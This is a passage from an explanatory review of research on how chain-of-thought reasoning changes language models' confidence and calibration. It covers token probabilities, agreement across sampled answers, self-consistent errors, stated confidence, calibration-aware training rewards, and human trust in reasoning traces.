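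P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes trace r, and P(a | x, r) is the probability it then gives to answer a. The token confidence after a single trace is only P(a | x, r) for that trace, so it does not include the uncertainty about which trace the model would write.

Suppose that 60% of a model's traces for some question contain the same mistake and lead to the wrong answer c. After one of these traces, c gets a probability of 0.97. The other 40% of traces lead elsewhere and leave c with 0.01. Anyone who looks at one of the mistaken traces sees a confidence of 0.97, but the average over all traces is

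$$0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.586$$

or about 0.59. The average doesn't reveal that c is wrong, but it does show that the model often reaches a different answer.

If the other 40% of traces lead to the right answer, and the model also gives that answer a probability of 0.97, its confidence would not help find mistakes because it is the same whether the model is right or wrong. Over many such questions, the model would be right about 40% of the time at a confidence of 0.97, so its ECE would be about 0.57.

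A trace can also make the right answer less likely. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 500 GSM8K problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It compared the log-probability of the correct answer's tokens with and without a trace. When the trace turned a wrong answer into a right one, the average log-probability rose by 2.46, multiplying a typical token's probability by about 12. When the trace turned a right answer into a wrong one, the average fell by 5.00, dividing a typical token's probability by about 150.

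The figures are less clear for problems that the model solved both ways. The paper's text describes a small gain, but its tables show drops of 0.47 on GSM8K and 4.76 on a set of logic puzzles. The large drop on problems where a trace led the model to a wrong answer fits the formula, since the model was judging the correct answer against a trace that led to a different one.

### Seven models on multiple-choice questions

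*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how reasoning changes a model's confidence in its answer, taken as the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses. The researchers gave seven models each question from MMLU, a set of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, under two prompts. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the other asked for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter.

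All seven models were more confident after reasoning. They were also more often right, which could justify some of the increase, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, narrowing the gap between them. Part of this difference may arise because right answers had less room to rise, since an answer that already has a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05.

The table shows the ECE for each model. The last two columns cover only questions where the model chose the same answer under both prompts.

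| Model | Direct | After reasoning | Direct, same answer | After reasoning, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

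Over all questions, reasoning raised the ECE of five models and slightly lowered that of the two OpenAI models. On questions where the answer stayed the same, ECE rose in all seven. Accuracy on those questions can't change, so the increase came entirely from changes in confidence. In the OpenAI models, reasoning seems to have corrected enough other answers to offset this increase over the full set.

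The effect varied by subject. In history and moral disputes, which need little step-by-step reasoning, accuracy hardly changed and often fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably. Someone who used token confidence to decide which answers to check would have missed more mistakes in these subjects after asking the model to reason.

Two examples show that the fit between trace and answer doesn't fully explain the model's confidence. In one, the question asks which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The correct answer is bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. In its trace, the model accepted all four options as symptoms, but it still chose bradycardia. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

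The other question asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in each of two scenes. In one, the narrator tells a two-year-old to get out and never come back. The model judged this acceptable in its reasoning trace, then chose the matching option with a probability of 94%. Fu and colleagues note that the probability was usually above 99% after correct reasoning. Token confidence was therefore still somewhat informative, but a 90% cut-off would have missed this mistake.

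### Hiding the answer in the trace

If confidence rises because the model has already reached an answer in its trace, removing that answer from the trace should lower confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* on four open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using four datasets. OK-VQA has questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, MathVista has math problems with pictures, MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level exam questions, and Oxford-IIIT Pet has questions about the breed of a cat or dog.

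They mainly wanted to know how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, starts with all the answers and removes the least confident ones first, tracking the error rate among those that remain. It compares the improvement with that of a perfect ranking, which would remove every wrong answer first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area gained over random removal by the confidence ranking}}{\text{area gained over random removal by a perfect ranking}}$$

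A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table compares token confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. For each measure, the first two columns come from Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without a prompt to reason, and the third from a version of the model trained to reason.

| Dataset | Token: direct | Token: prompted | Token: trained | Agreement: direct | Agreement: prompted | Agreement: trained |
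|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Prompting for reasoning made the ranking by token confidence much worse on every dataset, including the two where accuracy improved. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model answering directly, but its token confidence was almost useless for finding its errors.

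To test why reasoning lowered the PRR, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the model's final answer also appeared in its trace. They masked each mention of the answer in the trace and recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy didn't change. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model scored without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so the mentions of the answer had caused most of the loss.

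Masking helped much less on MathVista, where it raised the PRR from 0.115 to 0.200. Without reasoning, the PRR was 0.522. Random masking lowered the PRR to −0.032, perhaps because it destroyed parts of the calculation. A mathematical trace can also reveal the answer without stating it. If the 9 in "3 + 6 = 9" is hidden, for example, it is still easy to work out.

Other results support this explanation. On OK-VQA, the model was more confident in answers that its trace mentioned more often, even among wrong answers. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer at successive points in the trace and found that it rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model's confidence in an answer of 3 inches rose steadily as the trace approached that answer, although the correct answer was 2 inches.

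The model was less confident on average when its traces were longer, so length was not the cause. But when the researchers asked it to reason and answer again with its earlier attempts still in the conversation, its confidence rose to close to 100% from the second round on, with no gain in accuracy. Asking a model to confirm its answer in the same conversation is therefore a poor way to find out whether the answer is right.

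### Agreement and what it costs

Agreement avoids the main problem with token confidence because it depends on several traces. In the worked case above, about six in ten sampled traces would end in c. Agreement would therefore be about 0.6, close to the average of 0.59 and far below the 0.97 from a single trace.

In all four models that Welch and colleagues tested, reasoning improved the ranking by agreement on OK-VQA, MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision but worsened it on the pet photographs. One possible reason is that most mistakes on the photographs come from misreading the picture, so a new trace is likely to start from the same misreading. Reasoning also lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Token confidence usually had the lowest ECE of the measures they tested without reasoning, but agreement usually did with reasoning.

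Sampling takes a lot of computation because every sample needs a complete trace. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B generated about 1,400 tokens of reasoning for an average MathVista question, so ten samples take about 14,000. A direct answer from the ordinary version took one or two tokens. Running the samples at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Fewer samples also work, but ranking quality gradually declines as the number drops.

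Models tend to write more on problems they get wrong, so the length of a single trace is a signal of error that takes less compute. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used AUROC to measure how well length separates right from wrong answers in eight open text models. AUROC here is the chance that a random right answer has a shorter trace than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500 but between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, so a rule based on length may fail when the type of question changes.

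### When every trace makes the same mistake

Measuring agreement can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If all the traces in the worked case led to c, each would have a confidence of 0.97, as would the average, and agreement would be close to 1. This can happen when a model repeats a mistake on similar questions, such as those about the chef's potatoes.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes on trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the mistake self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking whether sampled answers agree therefore misses a greater share of a larger model's mistakes.

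Tan and colleagues then tested a measure closely related to agreement, which is how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers varied but 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent mistakes have perfect agreement by definition, while some right answers don't, so the measure ranks those right answers below the wrong ones. The AUROC for token probability also fell, from 0.82 when the wrong answers varied to 0.63 when they were self-consistent.

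These mistakes can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which 53 people on a graduate course had collected with 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was right in 52% of those cases, whereas 48% of all GPT-4.1's answers were right, so high agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

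GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.1, and its agreement was more informative. On GPQA-Diamond, 39% of its high-agreement answers were wrong when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, and 28% were wrong when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Nobody recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the main comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, though both models were right 48% of the time.

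Reasoning might itself make mistakes more uniform. Althoubi tested this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the parameters stayed the same, and sampling eight answers to each question. The collision index measures how often two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and n_a is the number of those that gave wrong answer a. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those five are the same, the index C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500 and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA-Diamond.

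The models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so the index might have risen only because the remaining mistakes were on harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model had at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine combinations with enough problems to compare.

Because the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, the vote was also in doubt on fewer problems. The share of problems with under half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Taking the most common answer captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned. Agreement was a slightly worse measure of confidence with reasoning on in both Qwen3 models. This differs from what Welch and colleagues found with images and what Ding found with GPT-4.1-mini. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make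 agreement more trustworthy, but in these tests agreement stayed useful where token confidence often failed.

### Adding token confidence or a second model

Althoubi tested whether token confidence could improve a majority vote by giving more weight to the better traces. None of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five datasets gave a significant improvement over a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

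The formula would predict this, because each trace makes the model confident in its own conclusion. Althoubi describes a result by Bahuguna in which the model was as confident in the answers that disagreed with the majority as in those that agreed. The median margin was 20.52 on the log scale, a ratio of about 800 million to one. Althoubi also found that, in a score combining six signals, higher token confidence counted against an answer from Qwen3-8B when the model reasoned and in its favour when the model did not. The larger Qwen3-32B showed no such reversal.

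Probabilities from earlier in the trace may be more useful, because the model hasn't yet settled on an answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages token confidence over overlapping stretches of the trace to find where it is low. Sharp drops often come with words such as "wait" and "think again". A program can use these averages to discard weak traces before the vote. Althoubi tested weighted votes but not this kind of filtering, so the negative result doesn't rule it out.

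A second model can catch some of the mistakes that the first one consistently makes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did so. They then trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer, and combined it with a similar classifier for the first model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent mistakes from 0.79 to 0.87.

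Choosing a model from another company may add little protection, however. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared models' judgements of true and false claims, read from their internal activations. With one method, the rate of shared wrong judgements was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. These rates aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because two models that both misjudge a true-or-false claim must make the same mistake, whereas open questions allow many different wrong answers. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the particular pair matters more than picking models from different companies.

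A confidence cut-off needs a similar test. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score to Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3, another open model family. On Olmo 3, that score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted to Olmo 3. A team that plans to accept any answer with 80% agreement should first try the rule on questions with known answers, using the same model and kind of task, and count how many accepted answers are wrong.

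## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted after reasoning

Measuring token confidence requires access to a model's probabilities, which most commercial reasoning models don't provide, and measuring agreement requires many samples. It is much easier to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Studies from 2025 disagree about whether reasoning makes this stated confidence more accurate.

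### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual knowledge, and the other four contain harder multiple-choice questions. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence in it, and chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

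The researchers measured expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published scores for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error. Without those two models, the count is 21 of 24.

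On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had an ECE of 0.042. Both were right about 72% of the time, so better answers don't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-32B chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used a wider range, though it rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

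To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model state its confidence again.

| Trace the model saw | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 0.161 | 0.341 |
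| No trace | 0.150 | 0.359 |

With the backtracking and alternatives removed, the trace contained only the steps that supported the final answer, and the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having possible objections to the answer in the trace.

Ordinary models' stated confidence also became better calibrated when the prompt contained three of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces as worked examples. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE 3.5 and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. GLM-4's ECE was 0.084 in the main comparison, so its real gain may be smaller than the drop from 0.150. Qwen2.5's accuracy stayed at 70.9%, so generated examples can improve a model's calibration without improving its answers.

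### Evidence that longer reasoning hurts

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

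They then looked only at questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions rose from low to high effort, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so o3-mini's average confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 points. This is a danger for anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence to catch mistakes. The rise doesn't show that longer reasoning worsens calibration overall, because a similar rise on questions the model answers correctly could lower its ECE. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes reasoning models as becoming more overconfident with deeper reasoning, without mentioning the average improvement.

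*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion with a different task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and asked models to guess them. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

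Without reasoning, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, but that gain was only ten statements and could be chance. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. The model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second task, about how strong the evidence is that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overstatement grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

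Searching the web helped far more than reasoning, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. But the reports are public and each label appears directly after its statement, so the model could have found the answers by searching.

This task also differs from the usual test of stated confidence, because the model had to estimate how sure climate scientists are of a claim rather than how likely its own guess was to be right. A model could overstate the scientists' confidence and still give its own guess a low chance of being right. The experiment is good evidence that longer reasoning can raise a model's estimates of scientific certainty, but it does not directly contradict Yoon and colleagues.

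### Missing facts and missing derivations

The type of question explains part of the disagreement. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on mathematics, science and factual questions. It also tested Skywork-32B, which had further reinforcement learning after training on R1's traces, and two much larger DeepSeek models. The table shows the ECE of each model's stated confidence. FreshQA is another set of factual questions, some of which rest on false premises.

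| Model | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-32B | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was much better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on mathematics and science but worse on both factual sets. Calibration had improved on TriviaQA, which is also factual. The results differ because the model can answer most TriviaQA questions but got only 7.3% of SimpleQA questions right.

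Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on how accurate the model is on the dataset. If R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stated 75% confidence in every answer, its ECE would be about 0.02 on TriviaQA, where it is right 72.7% of the time, and about 0.68 on SimpleQA, where it is right about 7% of the time.

AUROC isn't affected in this way. It hardly changed between the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen on either factual set, going from 0.769 to 0.782 on TriviaQA and from 0.615 to 0.611 on SimpleQA. On AIME it rose from 0.695 to 0.813, and on GPQA-Diamond from 0.603 to 0.798. For this pair, reasoning made mistakes easier to identify mainly where the answer could be worked out. A model can check a derivation by trying another route, but thinking for longer won't supply a date of birth it never learned.

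The smaller reasoning models also declined to answer much less often. Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions across SimpleQA and FreshQA, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76. On the questions that only the reasoning model attempted, it was right 3.7% of the time at an average confidence of about 75%. These extra attempts account for only some of its higher ECE. On questions that both models attempted, its ECE was still higher, at 0.640 compared with 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B.

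DeepSeek-R1 also declined far fewer questions than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but its calibration was better on every set. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. The harm on factual questions may therefore occur mostly in smaller models, though R1 and V3 differ in more than whether they reason.

### Longer traces and extra effort

A reasoning model is trained differently from its ordinary counterpart, so its better calibration doesn't show that more tokens would help either model. Testing that requires comparing different token budgets for the same model. Yoon and colleagues made both kinds of comparison. When they interrupted three reasoning models at successive points in their traces, calibration generally improved as the trace went on. When they added "Wait," at the end to make a model continue, calibration didn't reliably improve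 further. The content of the extra tokens seems to matter more than their number.

Zeng and colleagues found that when trace length was left to the model, longer traces on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions probably cause both the longer traces and the lower confidence, so forcing a model to write more on an easy question wouldn't reproduce this pattern.

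Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence figure. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average, while a request to find flaws improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers given 90 to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

Asking a model to assess its answer in a second turn of the same conversation can make its stated confidence less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.324 to 0.551 on SimpleQA. But the same procedure lowered Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, so it may help a non-reasoning model on problems it usually gets wrong.

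### Confidence ranges from newer models

A model can also express uncertainty as a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, flagship models of late 2025. For each statistic, they had to give an estimate and a range that would contain the true value with 95% probability.

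The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained it 42.6% of the time, GPT-5.2's 20.0%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%. More effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often. The comparison between effort levels is imperfect because the models didn't always answer the same questions. For instance, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of tokens and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions at the lowest setting.

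In a small trial, web search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%, while GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, though not significantly. The researchers had calculated the statistics from raw data so that the exact figures wouldn't appear in published sources. This probably explains the contrast with the climate statements, where a search could find the label itself.

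Hobor and colleagues could correct the ranges afterwards with a method called conformal prediction. It requires some questions with known answers. For each of these, the program divides the model's error by the width of its range:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{u_i - l_i}$$

Here ŷᵢ is the estimate, yᵢ is the true value, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the range. The program then finds a number q that is at least as large as about 95% of these scores, and makes every new range extend q times its original width on either side of the estimate. If q is 1.5 and the model estimates 30%, with a range from 28 to 32%, the original width is 4 points, so the corrected range extends 6 points on either side, from 24 to 36%.

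This brought most groups of questions close to the 95% target but made the range wider and less informative. The correction holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to calculate q, and it doesn't change the estimate itself.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer equally whether the model was sure or guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method, RLCR, gives an answer with stated confidence q the reward

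$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right]$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and it is then p². A model whose answer has a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 for stating 0.6, but only 0.24 for stating 0.95. Because p² grows with p, the model also can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

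"Beyond Binary Rewards: Training LMs to Reason About Their Uncertainty" reports training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, which gave the model a visible reason for doubt. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of 0.37. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would have the same ECE, because it would be wrong 37% of the time. RLCR, which also rewards the model for calibrated confidence, lowered the ECE to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%.

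On six other sets of questions, ECE averaged 0.40 before reinforcement learning, 0.46 after the ordinary kind and 0.21 after RLCR. Most of RLCR's gain came from its reward, not from the model analysing its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinarily trained model for that analysis lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still reached 0.09 when told to skip it.

The damage from ordinary reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the good results for Skywork-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The difference may be because those models write long traces with a lot of backtracking, while the ordinarily trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, which leaves little room to consider an alternative.

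*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a simpler approach that leaves the trace and answer unchanged. The model answers each question several times and learns to state the share of its answers that were right as its confidence. This improved calibration without direct training on how to reason.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimate can reflect only how hard the question looks, so its training target is the model's success rate over several attempts at that question. The second can also reflect the reasoning trace, so its target is whether that particular answer is right. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 7-billion-parameter model's stated confidence.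 For CALIBER, this is the confidence stated after reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the answer format | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

Finlay and colleagues used the mathematics questions in the table to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the scores in that column are probably a little too favorable. The other three columns don't have this problem. When they swapped the two training targets, ECE on those three sets rose for both model sizes, which supports matching each target to what the model has seen.

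On unfamiliar questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence also rose after reasoning by an average of 5.0 points for right answers and fell by 3.6 for wrong ones. These changes are small, but in earlier tests token confidence had risen for both right and wrong answers.

Training didn't solve the problem of missing facts. Both model sizes answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and even after CALIBER the ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger. That implies average confidence of roughly 35% and 45%, many times their accuracy.

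A low ECE can also be misleading after this kind of training. One competing method had the 30-billion-parameter model state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost equal to CALIBER's 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with CALIBER's 0.797. The model trained with the competing method had learned roughly how often it was right and reported nearly the same confidence each time.

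### How readers respond to a fluent trace

Readers also judge an answer by its reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on high-school graduates, who had studied the subjects but generally couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25.

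| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Seeing the full trace made readers accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. These figures support only half of the researchers' conclusion that traces make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Readers were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, which resembles how models benefited from seeing alternatives in their traces. However, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

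The evidence of misplaced trust is stronger among people who found the trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right, and 43.9% of those they accepted were wrong. When people found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged more accurately. But people rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

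*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with deliberately flawed reasoning. Readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who missed the flaw still reported high trust. Leaving out a step hardly affected agreement or trust, perhaps because readers assumed the missing step was too obvious to state.

Hedging words in a reasoning trace are not a reliable sign that the model is in doubt. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that "maybe" and "perhaps" tended to appear with higher token confidence, while phrases about checking for a mistake tended to appear with lower confidence.
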